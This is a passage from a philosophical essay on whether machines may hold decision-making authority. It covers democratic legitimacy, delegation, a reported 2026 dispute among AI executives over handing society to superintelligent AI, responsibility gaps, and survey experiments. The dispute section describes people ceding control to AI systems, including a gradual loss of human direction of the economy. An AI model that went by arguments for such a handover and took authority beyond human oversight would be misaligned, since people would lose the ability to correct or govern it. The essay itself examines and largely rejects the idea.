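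The example is limited because the money belongs to the friend. A law on disability benefits has to cover everybody, so people can't each decide for themselves, and somebody has to make the law. A theory of legitimacy therefore also has to explain how anyone gets the right to decide for people who disagree.

### Coins, juries and epistemic proceduralism

Estlund objects to the view that democracy gives a government the right to decide simply because it is fair. Tossing a coin between two proposals is also fair, since all citizens are equally unable to affect the result, and it costs much less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss, so Estlund concludes that people value voting partly because they expect voters to judge at least somewhat better than chance.

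Estlund uses juries as his model for combining fairness with good judgment. If a jury convicts a man his jailer believes is innocent, the jailer still has a duty not to release him. If the jury acquits him, his neighbours have a duty not to punish him themselves. These duties don't depend on whether the verdict is correct. If they did, everyone could act on their own opinion of the case. But the duties would disappear if juries reached their verdicts at random. A verdict is binding because of the kind of procedure that produced it, partly because that procedure tends to find the truth.

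Estlund calls this structure epistemic proceduralism and applies it to laws. Suppose a man's just tax bill would be £3,000, but parliament, after a proper debate, sets it at £3,400. On Estlund's view he owes the £3,400, although a sufficiently unjust law would not bind him. Democracy has to be more accurate than chance and the most accurate of the procedures acceptable from every reasonable point of view, but it needn't be the most accurate procedure overall.

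A machine that made better decisions than voters would therefore be less of a problem for Estlund's theory than for a defence of democracy based only on accuracy. The best-known defence of that kind uses a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority will pick it about 99.9% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* reports the common objection that real voters aren't independent, since much of politics consists of persuading people. If a machine were right even more often than the majority, anyone who valued democracy only for its accuracy would have to prefer the machine. Estlund could accept that the machine makes better laws but still deny that anyone has a duty to obey them.

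Estlund argues that a good procedure can create duties for people who never agreed to it, because refusing consent sometimes makes no moral difference. In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but refusing to agree would be wrong, so the order binds him just as if he had agreed. Estlund thinks citizens are in a similar position towards a democratic government.

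The same reasoning could favour a machine. If only a machine could coordinate the hospitals in a deadly epidemic, it might be wrong to refuse its instructions. Estlund could reply that reasonable people would still have to accept the machine as the right one to follow, but in such an emergency they might. The argument therefore rules out giving a machine authority merely because of its expertise, but allows it when people would be wrong to refuse that authority.

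### Equality or results

Other philosophers rest democracy's authority on equality. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and that even honest people tend to judge in favour of their own interests. A woman without a vote has reason to expect that the laws will neglect interests she understands better than others do. She can also see that her judgment counts for less. Equal votes let everyone see that the law treats them as equals, which a wise ruler could not achieve by secretly giving everyone's interests equal weight.

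Niko Kolodny's *Rule Over None II* (2014) is about people's standing towards one another. A servant with a kind master may live well, but is still the master's inferior. Laws are commands backed by force, so citizens who have less say over them stand in a similar relation to those who have more. Kolodny thinks citizens avoid this when everyone has an equal opportunity to influence the decisions that bind them all.

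Richard Arneson disagrees with both. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that justice is an independent standard for judging governments, and that people should choose whichever form of government meets it best. A vote gives a person a small amount of power over other people's lives, and Arneson thinks nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them leads to better results. If voters made just laws 70% of the time and a council of experts did so 95% of the time, he would favour the council. He also doubts that it insults anybody to act on a true belief about who judges best.

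Arneson's view appeals to anyone who suffers under one of the voters' unjust laws, since having had an equal say in it may be little comfort. But it also implies that the retired doctor does wrong only by creating risk. If he never made a mistake, never caused confusion and led nobody to imitate him, an instrumentalist could not explain what was wrong with his taking over other people's claims.

The argument from equality is weaker against a machine ruler than against a human one. If a single machine made all the laws, its builders were long dead, and nobody could alter it, no citizen would have more influence than any other, because none would have any. Nobody would be another person's inferior, and no group could say that society trusted its judgment less than its neighbours'. If equality among people were all that mattered, this machine would be as acceptable as Estlund's coin, and it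 would presumably make much better laws.

In practice, some people would own, train and repair the machine, and they would have power over everyone else. Their power explains most of what is worrying about machine rule at present. Someone who objects even to the machine with no living owners needs a different reason, such as the value of a community governing itself.

### Machines that govern

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) judges power by three values: individual liberty, equality in people's relations with one another, and collective self-determination, which means that people jointly shape the terms on which they live. These values raise separate questions about what power is for, how its holders use it, and who holds it. Lazar thinks that good answers to the first two questions don't settle the third. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions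 about users' posts, often reaches sensible decisions by careful procedures. But Facebook chose to create the board, and Lazar concludes that it has no authority to govern the users. In Lazar's view, that authority has to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

Some of this governing happens without any command that people could disobey. Lazar imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes it impossible to steal or to hit anyone. The city needs no law against theft, and its residents have no duty to obey one. Yet they can ask what gave whoever chose which actions to make impossible the right to do so. The benefit office could do something similar with a website that blocks a form if the medical report records that the applicant can walk more than fifty metres. Someone would then have decided the woman's case even though she never received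 a refusal.

Lazar also thinks that AI systems can exercise power themselves, and aren't always just tools that companies use to exercise it. A system does so when it makes decisions that materially affect people and that its makers can't foresee or control. Lazar's example is Anthropic's model Claude, which the company trained on a written list of principles. The principles in the early list overlapped, sometimes conflicted and weren't ranked, so the model did much of the interpreting. When such a model refuses a user's request, both the company and the model have limited what the user can do. In Lazar's view, this doesn't make the model morally responsible for the refusal.

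Stone and Mittelstadt criticise writers who treat an automated system as legitimate once it is fair, accurate and efficient. They don't conclude that every such system needs its own vote. Employers, for example, already have a lawful power to choose whom to hire, and may keep it when they use software. A new question of legitimacy arises when automation gives power to someone new or changes what that power can do. They also accept that good ends can sometimes justify an illegitimate power. There was an overriding reason to let the apartheid government in South Africa enforce the law against murder, even though it had no right to rule and its lack of legitimacy remained a problem to solve.

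### Passing authority to a machine

If parliament has the right to decide who gets benefits, whether it can pass that right to a machine depends on which kind of decision the machine makes. Original decisions settle what the rule or goal will be, while applying decisions apply it to particular cases. Parliament made an original decision when it chose fifty metres, and the office makes an applying decision when it finds that the woman can walk two hundred.

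Governments routinely let others apply their decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of insurance. Legislators and regulators decide who may sell it, how much capital sellers need, and which kinds of discrimination they must avoid. Insurers then set each customer's premium within those limits. Stone and Mittelstadt recommend the same arrangement for automated systems, with public bodies setting the limits and experts handling the technical details. On this view, a machine that parliament has properly approved has the same right as an official to refuse the woman's claim, but the retired doctor still has no right to refuse it.

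Original decisions are harder to delegate. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws, because the people gave it only the power to make laws, not to appoint other lawmakers. By this reasoning, parliament could let a machine apply the fifty-metre rule but not let it choose the distance.

Applying a rule often involves choices that the rule leaves open. Medical evidence may show only how likely it is that someone can walk fifty metres. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 uncertain claims. If it refuses a claim only when that likelihood is at least 90%, it makes 10 wrongful refusals and 80 wrongful payments. If the threshold is 60%, it makes 50 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful payments. The statute doesn't specify which threshold is better. If the supplier's engineers pick it, a private company has decided how to balance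 disabled people's needs against public money.

Stone and Mittelstadt find a similar transfer of power in COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. When American courts began using its scores in deciding whom to detain before trial, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence that had belonged to the state. Reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court should detain to prevent one crime, so technical expertise can't settle the question.

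Human officials also make small original decisions. An official who decides whether a walking stick counts as "help" adds to the rule. Legal systems tolerate this because courts and legislators can notice what officials have done and reverse it. Delegation to a machine seems acceptable if the authorised body can likewise find out what the machine has in effect decided and take the power back.

People must be able to take back the authority to decide, in practice as well as on paper. If 90% of voters approved a law under which a machine would set all benefits for ever and no later parliament could interfere, the vote would be democratic, but children who grew up under the machine would have had no part in it and couldn't undo it. A law that allowed later parliaments to interfere might help them very little if, after thirty years, nobody knew how to run the benefits system without the machine.

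### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Their reasoning, as Mills describes it, is instrumental. If AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, people would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to insist on keeping control. Supporters point to self-driving cars, as Moor did in 1979, and say people should drive much less once the cars are safer.

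Mills connected this view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had told the *New York Times* in February that for decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also reported Amodei as saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives had already been speaking out against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wanted the industry to build technology that gives all humans greater agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for people's agency, control and voice in the future is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief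 denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces the post. Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but added that even if it were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. He wrote that the same reasoning "applies word for word against governance by AI". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, writes that Axios stood by its report and notes how closely Altman's comments resembled Amodei's stated position.

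Like Estlund, Amodei grants for the sake of argument that the autocrat decides better, and still denies that this gives the autocrat the right to rule. Amodei goes further than Estlund by saying "never". Lazar, by contrast, thinks a grave emergency could justify unaccountable power, and it would be hard to tell people facing a pandemic that self-determination always comes first.

The reply also distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei opposes the first and has mixed views on the second, which can save lives but may also eliminate jobs or let AI improve faster than people can control. This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict with the February remark, because people who let a car brake by itself do not give up their say in making the laws.

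The same software might brake for a child, which is a task, and decide how much risk every car in a country should impose on pedestrians to save its passengers time, which is closer to making law. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described one possible future economy, where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. Distributing a country's income is one of the main things governments do, but whether these systems would be governing depends on whether people had chosen their principles and could change them.

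A society could also lose control one task at a time. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, describes this in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*. Suppose AI systems can run a company better than people can, so that human managers only slow it down. Competition will push the owners to stop interfering, and if this happens throughout the economy, people may no longer direct it. Each owner would have delegated only what was theirs to delegate, but no public body would have authorised the result. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told a Harvard audience that many people in the industry expect such a future because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

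None of the executives in the dispute defended government by AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi thought the Axios report was uncharitable to Anthropic, because everyone who uses an AI agent already leaves some decisions to it. He was more troubled that the companies reject a handover to AI but have no workable plan to keep people in charge.

### How a responsibility gap could arise

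Suppose parliament properly authorises the benefit machine, and it then refuses a man who can't walk at all. He misses his rent and loses his home. Parliament had the right to let the machine decide, but it may be hard to find anyone who is to blame for what happened to him.

Blame usually requires both control and knowledge. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) uses an account by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On this account, an agent can be morally responsible for a choice only if the choice involves the possibility of doing right or wrong, the agent can understand and judge the options, and the agent has the control needed to choose between them.

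Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can leave nobody who meets such conditions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. A learning machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. Applied to the man who lost his home, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have known that it might happen.
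2. The designers didn't write the rule that led to the refusal. The machine learned it from thousands of later cases, and they could not have predicted it.
3. The officials who used the machine didn't choose the rule either, and couldn't see it inside the system.
4. The machine made the decision, but a machine is not something that anyone can fairly blame.
5. Nobody, therefore, can fairly take the blame.

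Matthias calls this the responsibility gap, and the achievement gap is its reverse.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they control what it does. The commander ordered the mission but did not pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

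AI systems can now discuss right and wrong in detail, so the claim that the machine itself isn't responsible needs some defence. Dai allows that current or future systems might represent complicated moral judgments, but doubts that they have the control needed to act on them. The benefit machine, for example, might classify a refusal as unjust and still be unable to do anything except send it.

### Whether there is a gap, and whether it does harm

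Critics say that the argument requires too much foresight for blame. A man who lets an untrained guard dog run loose near a school can't know which child it will bite, but he is to blame if it bites one. The designers of the benefit machine likewise knew that it would sometimes go wrong. They were careless if they released it without proper tests, and the office's managers were careless if the office ignored a rising number of complaints. Many supposed gaps in responsibility disappear when we identify who took which risk.

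But suppose everyone took reasonable care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare autonomous weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand any flood they could reasonably be expected to plan for. If a much worse flood destroys it, the deaths are terrible but may be nobody's fault. On this view, the man who lost his home is the victim of either somebody's carelessness or an accident, and neither leaves a gap in responsibility.

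Defenders of the gap can answer that a wrongful refusal differs from a flood because an official who read the same file and decided that a man who can't walk was able to would have done wrong. When a machine takes over the work, mistakes that would have been someone's fault become accidents. In the earlier example, officials wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 valid claims and a machine wrongly refuses 25. If carelessness explains 10 of the officials' mistakes and none of the machine's, ten people lose the chance to blame somebody, but 25 fewer people are wrongly refused. The gap looks like a real change in people's moral situation, though in this example the loss looks fairly small compared with the reduction in wrongful refusals.

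A person might also close the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A minister could do the same for every refusal the benefit machine issues. She would have to explain mistakes, compensate for them and perhaps resign. It is less clear that she would deserve blame for a mistake she could not have prevented, since a woman who offers to serve her brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of his crime.

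The opposite danger is that blame will fall on whoever is nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever the computer drove. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but the company chose an arrangement in which one person had to stay alert for hours while a machine drove.

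Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that responsibility gaps can be welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, whoever chooses must let one of them die. A doctor may feel guilty for years after making a reasonable choice, and the dead patient's family may blame her for it. Letting a machine choose could spare her both. His argument resembles Scanlon's reason for sometimes not wanting a choice, and it seems persuasive when both options are tragic and neither is wrong.

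Extending this to decisions that are merely unpleasant would be dangerous. An official may feel better after leaving refusals to a machine, but some of the discomfort of refusing people is useful because it makes officials recheck doubtful files. And the ventilator case is tragic only if the hospital could not have bought a second ventilator. If its managers decided against buying one last year, they don't deserve relief from blame, though the doctor may.

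### Hiding behind a tool

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham described a way of avoiding blame that they call agency laundering. People launder their agency by passing a decision through a process that looks neutral or accurate, so that their responsibility for the result is harder to see. The term compares this to money laundering, in which criminals pass money through a respectable business. Agency laundering differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame, because somebody is at fault and using a machine helps to conceal this.

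Suppose a minister wants to cut spending on disability benefits but doesn't want to defend the cut. She tells the supplier to lower the machine's confidence threshold for refusing a claim from 90% to 60%. In the example above, this raises wrongful refusals from 10 to 50. When claimants protest, she says that an objective system assessed every case and that she never interferes in individual decisions. Both statements could be true. But she chose the setting that caused 40 of those wrongful refusals, and her statements lead people to think that nobody made that choice.

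The minister set out to mislead people, but laundering can also be unplanned. In one of Rubel and his colleagues' cases, ProPublica reporters found in 2017 that advertisers on Facebook could target people in categories such as "Jew hater", which an algorithm had generated from what users wrote in their profiles. No employee had thought of the category, but Facebook had built the system, profited from it, and let it offer categories that nobody had checked. Saying that the algorithm made the categories therefore leaves out what the company did.

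People have long done this without computers. A company that has already decided to dismiss 200 workers may pay consultants to recommend it. Software makes the method cheaper and more convincing, because most people can't inspect the program and many assume it has no motives. The idea of a responsibility gap may make avoiding blame even easier. If the public comes to believe that nobody is responsible for what learning machines do, people like the minister will have an excuse.

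Another minister might announce the same cut in parliament and take responsibility for it. The same forty people would lose the same money, but the first minister has also deceived the public and damaged the voters' ability to govern themselves, since they can't challenge or remove a minister over a decision they don't know about. An instrumentalist can explain much of what is wrong with this by pointing to the bad policies that follow when politicians escape scrutiny. But even if both ministers retired the next day and the cut was never reversed, the first would still have hidden a decision that the voters were entitled to judge.

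### Whether somebody has to answer

Many reasons for wanting someone to answer for a decision are instrumental. People who expect to answer for their mistakes take more care, and an investigation can prevent the same mistake from happening again. Victims also need compensation, and someone has to pay it. Other arrangements can serve some of these purposes. Since 1974 New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return has largely taken away their right to sue. A similar fund could pay everyone the benefit machine wrongly refuses, and engineers could correct the machine without deciding who was to blame.

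To test whether anything matters besides the outcome, suppose the machine wrongly refuses to pay two men. Within three weeks both have their money, the same compensation and an accurate account of what went wrong, and the office has fixed the fault. An official who approved the system visits one of them, tells him that the office wronged him, answers his questions and apologises. The other man receives everything automatically. He is easy-going and satisfied with the payment, and a visit would not have made him feel any better.

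Someone who thinks the second man should have had the visit anyway believes that answering for a decision is valuable for its own sake. Sparrow gives a reason for thinking so in the case of war. He argues that even enemies' lives matter enough that someone should accept responsibility for ending them, and that an army that kills people without doing so treats them like vermin. The second man has lost much less, but the office did wrong him, and if it pays him without anyone acknowledging the wrong, it treats the wrong like a billing error.

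An apology matters partly because it shows that the office will behave better in future, but people also want apologies from dying relatives who will never have the chance to hurt them again. So demanding that someone answer for a decision seems to be mainly a means to better decisions, with some procedural value of its own when the decision has wronged somebody. That value is probably greater when the wrong is serious, and when the victim had no choice about being under the decision-maker's power.

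Even then, it doesn't require a person to make each decision. The official who apologised had never seen the man's file before the mistake was discovered. She could answer for the refusal because she had approved the machine, knew what it was for and had the power to put things right. Nobody has wronged the woman who can walk two hundred metres, and nobody owes her an apology. But if she asks why the limit is fifty metres, someone with authority over the rule should be able to tell her.

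## Experiments on human and machine decision-makers

Many arguments about process depend on what most people would think of an imagined case. Researchers have put such cases to thousands of people, usually by giving one group a story in which a person makes a decision and another group the same story with a machine deciding. If people rate the machine's decision as worse, they must care about something that differs between the two stories.

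These experiments are hard to interpret because participants may distrust a machine even when a story says that it decided well. The results bear on whether process matters in itself only if participants believed that the outcomes were equal, as the story stated. Most of this research also predates capable chatbots, so it records earlier attitudes to machines.

### Machines that decide well

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies. In most of them, online participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to make a certain kind of decision. About 240 people took part in each of the simpler studies. For life-and-death decisions on the road, the average rating was 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program. For parole decisions, it was 3.42 for a committee and 1.80 for a supercomputer.

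Neither story described a result, so participants may have assumed that the machine would decide badly. Bigman and Gray therefore wrote stories with known results. In one, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation with a 5% risk of death. Nobody can reach his parents, so either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. When Jason died, the doctor's average rating was 2.81 and the computer's was 1.91. When he recovered, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71. The results were similar in a study of drone strikes with 485 participants. People gave higher ratings when the missile killed a terrorist than when it killed four children, but they preferred a colonel to a computer about as strongly in both cases.

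The outcomes in these stories are the same for the doctor and the computer, but the risks may not be. Participants rated whether HealthComp should make such decisions, and one success is little evidence of how it would do with other children. Another study addressed this by giving 201 people the success rates and asking them to choose between the doctor and the computer. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer, compared with 72% when the computer's rate was 95%.

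When two options are otherwise equal, even a tiny preference settles the choice, so the 93% who chose the doctor in the first case did not necessarily feel strongly about having a human decide. The second case is better evidence of how strong the preference is. If participants believed the figures, choosing the doctor meant 20 more failures in every 100 decisions, and most people wouldn't accept that. The 28% who still chose the doctor may have cared a great deal about having a human decide, or they may not have believed that a computer could do so well.

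Success rates seem to have much less effect when people can't compare them directly. Bigman and Gray asked another 482 people to rate either the doctor or the computer alone, and found no significant difference between success rates of 75% and 95%. The computer with the 95% rate scored 2.63, and the doctor with the 75% rate scored 2.94. Many experiments in this field rely on a sentence in a story to tell readers how accurate a decision-maker is, but readers may not take it into account.

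Bigman and Gray think people object to machines partly because they believe machines lack minds. Participants rated how well each decision-maker could think and plan, and how much it could feel things such as pain and fear. The machines scored close to the minimum for feeling. Beliefs about thinking and feeling both helped explain the aversion in several studies, but only beliefs about thinking did so in the story where Jason recovered. This makes it harder to find Véliz's argument about feeling in public opinion, because people who doubt that HealthComp can think may simply expect it to make mistakes. Giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it claim to have emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable.

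People were much more willing to let the computer advise than decide. Out of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing its recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

### Objections to calculating

People may object less to machines than to the way they expect machines to decide. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (2022), Dietvorst and Bartels proposed that people expect algorithms to be consequentialists. They asked 707 people about seven decisions a health insurer makes, such as whom to send advertisements and whether to pay for a prescribed medicine. For every decision, participants thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to consider only measurable costs and benefits.

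Another 706 people said how likely they would be to change insurers if an algorithm took over one of these decisions. On a five-point scale, their average answer was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for prescriptions, which participants saw as the most moral of the seven decisions.

To separate who decides from how they decide, Dietvorst and Bartels then told 1,605 people that either a new employee or an algorithm would handle prescriptions. Some participants also read that the company would train the new decision-maker to maximise measurable outcomes. The table shows how inclined participants were to change insurers, excluding those who failed a comprehension check.

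| New decision-maker | No such training | Trained to maximise outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training roughly halves the gap between the employee and the algorithm, from 0.81 to 0.42. Much of the objection to the algorithm therefore seems to be about its method, which a person could also use.

The outcomes in the story weren't equal, so this may not show that people reject the view that only outcomes matter. A customer could reasonably expect an insurer that counts only measurable costs to refuse more of the expensive medicines, so someone who cared only about patients' health might have good reason to switch. A utilitarian also wouldn't recommend maximising whatever an insurance company chooses to measure.

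Two other studies by Dietvorst and Bartels, with 201 and 405 people, came closer to a matched pair. Participants compared a person with an algorithm for six decisions about which of two groups should get something, ranging from shop coupons to a helicopter rescue in a flood. They were told that the person and the algorithm were equally accurate and performed equally well. On a scale from 1 (only ever the person) to 7 (only ever the algorithm), the averages in the smaller study ran from 4.41 for the decision people saw as least morally relevant to 3.09 for the one they saw as most morally relevant. A general distrust of computers can't easily explain this, because it would apply to coupons too. In the larger study, moral relevance still made a difference after the researchers controlled for how important people thought the decision was.

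It isn't clear what "accurate" means when a helicopter must go first to either four 60-year-olds or two 20-year-olds. Participants who thought the younger pair should come first may have feared that the algorithm, however accurate, would save the older four.

### A hearing before a robot judge

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether people see any value in a hearing before a machine. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith, who wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John loses in every version, but the stories varied in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm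 considered them and assessed his credibility and emotions.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average they rated the human procedures 0.47 points higher than the algorithmic ones. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and a decision that people could trace raised it by 0.31. In March 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The gap between human and algorithmic procedures was 0.58 points, a hearing added 0.29, and a traceable decision added 0.30.

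A hearing did not raise the human judge's perceived fairness significantly more than the machine's. If both give John a hearing, the gap between them stays about the same. It narrows only when the machine offers something that the human procedure lacks. A hearing and a traceable decision together add about 0.59 points, so a machine that offers both should seem roughly as fair as a human judge who offers neither. A benefit office that gives claimants no hearing might therefore look no less fair if it replaced its officials with a machine that gave them one.

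Chen and colleagues tried to keep outcomes equal. The bail story, for example, described both the judges and the algorithm as highly accurate, but participants still estimated that the algorithm would be correct less often. The researchers estimate that this belief accounts for 29.3% of the fairness gap in the bail experiment. The belief that the algorithm was less thorough accounts for 27.3%, and the belief that it understood John's perspective less well accounts for 12.0%. Doubts about whether John felt he had a good chance to put his case account for only 2.0%.

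The last figure means that people rarely marked the machine down because they thought it gave John less of a say. They do seem to care about having a say, since a hearing raised the ratings of humans and machines alike. The figure for thoroughness is ambiguous. A person might want John's judge to consider every fact because that prevents mistakes, or because John deserves that much attention even if the answer is obvious.

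All four percentages also depend on the assumption that doubts about accuracy cause low fairness ratings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this from the data. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might instead give it low marks for everything, including accuracy.

### When people expect equal accuracy

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), a study of government decisions, found an objection that beliefs about accuracy did not explain. The 1,598 participants, Americans recruited online, each read about three decisions: where police should search everyone for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. The researchers varied how much of the work a computer did and did not say how any decision turned out.

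On a seven-point scale, participants gave the highest average fairness rating, 5.20, to officials who considered a computer's assessment but always made their own as well. Ratings for officials who worked without a computer (4.89) and officials who usually just followed the computer (4.84) did not differ significantly. A computer that decided alone scored lowest, at 4.64, still above the middle of the scale.

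Participants expected the computer alone to be about as accurate as the officials alone. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for each person's beliefs about accuracy, the computer's disadvantage hardly changed. They conclude that people don't reject fully automated decisions merely because they expect more mistakes. This is better evidence that people care about process than their responses to a story in which they are told that two decision-makers are equally accurate.

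However, participants rated the accuracy of a forecast, not the quality of the decision that followed. A computer might predict violence in a neighbourhood perfectly and then order a search of everyone there, while an officer with the same forecast might decide against the search because it would subject hundreds of innocent people to it. Also, no official could override the computer's decisions, so the comparison has the same fault as the original benefit pair, in which two factors changed together. People may have objected to the lack of an override, and they might object just as much to an official whom nobody could overrule.

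### Charm

In the stories about John Smith, participants judged how someone else was treated. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked people to imagine that the decision was about them. In their first study, 118 people compared two companies to which they had supposedly applied for a job. An experienced manager would make the decision at one company, and an AI program would make it at the other. Participants rated the program as more impartial, by an average of 4.2 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but 76.7% preferred the manager.

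The participants might have valued human judgment more than impartiality, but they also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. Their preference for the manager may therefore have been partly about the outcome. One participant complained that a machine wouldn't take their charm into account, but wanting to benefit from one's charm is hardly a moral objection to machines.

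Claudy and colleagues then asked 369 people to choose between a human and an AI for decisions about hiring, redundancies, university places and loans, and told them that the human was biased. When the bias was in the participant's favour, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it was against them and 37% when they didn't know which way it went. People who don't know whom a bias will help have little opportunity to favour themselves, so their answers may be the best guide to what participants considered fair, although they may also just have wanted to avoid a gamble.

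In a third study, 318 people imagined themselves as shop managers applying for a new post. Of those whose profession respected them, 19.3% wanted an AI to interview them, compared with 41.4% of those whose profession looked down on them. Most of the second group still chose a human interviewer, perhaps because they valued meeting a person or thought they could win one over.

### Getting used to machines

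A preference for human decision-makers might also reflect unfamiliarity. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, asked three groups of about 100 people who should make decisions in 18 situations, including criminal sentencing and how closely one car should follow another. Personality, empathy and attitude to risk did not consistently predict the answers. In the two groups that were also asked about their experience, people were more likely to prefer computers for a decision if they had already heard of computers making it.

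People who like computers may read more about them, so Kramer and colleagues also tested whether reading could change participants' preferences. They gave 177 people a short article about kidney exchanges, in which patients swap donors when their own willing donors are a poor match. Afterwards, the average preference moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Even an article that said only that either humans or computers could run an exchange had an effect. Since the same people answered the same question before and after reading, some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

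A follow-up with 154 people suggests why familiarity matters. Participants imagined learning from an authority they trusted that computers already ran some exchanges. This moved them 0.78 points towards computers. If the authority added that nobody yet knew whether computers did better than people, they moved 0.29 points towards humans. They seem to have taken hospitals' use of computers as a sign that the computers worked well. So part of what looks like discomfort with the unfamiliar may be doubt about accuracy.

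### Robots, repairmen and engineers

Participants in a more recent experiment judged a human and a machine alike. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, surveyed 1,002 US adults in August 2025. They read that a mine train with no brakes is about to crash and kill the four miners on board, unless it is switched onto a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Of those who read about a repairman at the switch, 71.1% thought it permissible for him to divert the train. The percentage was the same among those who read about an advanced repair robot.

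This experiment fixes the outcome more firmly than the others do, because readers know who will die whichever way the train goes. Its result is compatible with Bigman and Gray's, because they asked whether a machine should decide, while Chen and Xie asked what a machine already at the switch may do. A person could think that nobody should have put a robot there but that, since it is there, it may save the four. Chen and Xie cite similar results from 2025 by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found across thirteen studies that people hold humans and robots to similar standards in such dilemmas, though they blame humans less for doing nothing.

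Two further groups read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. One group was asked whether the robot could permissibly divert the train, and only 61.8% said yes. The second was asked whether the engineers could permissibly program it to do so, and 62.9% said yes, a difference from the other groups of borderline statistical significance. Most people presumably know that somebody programs robots, yet reminding them lowered approval by about nine percentage points, even though the outcome for the miners was the same.

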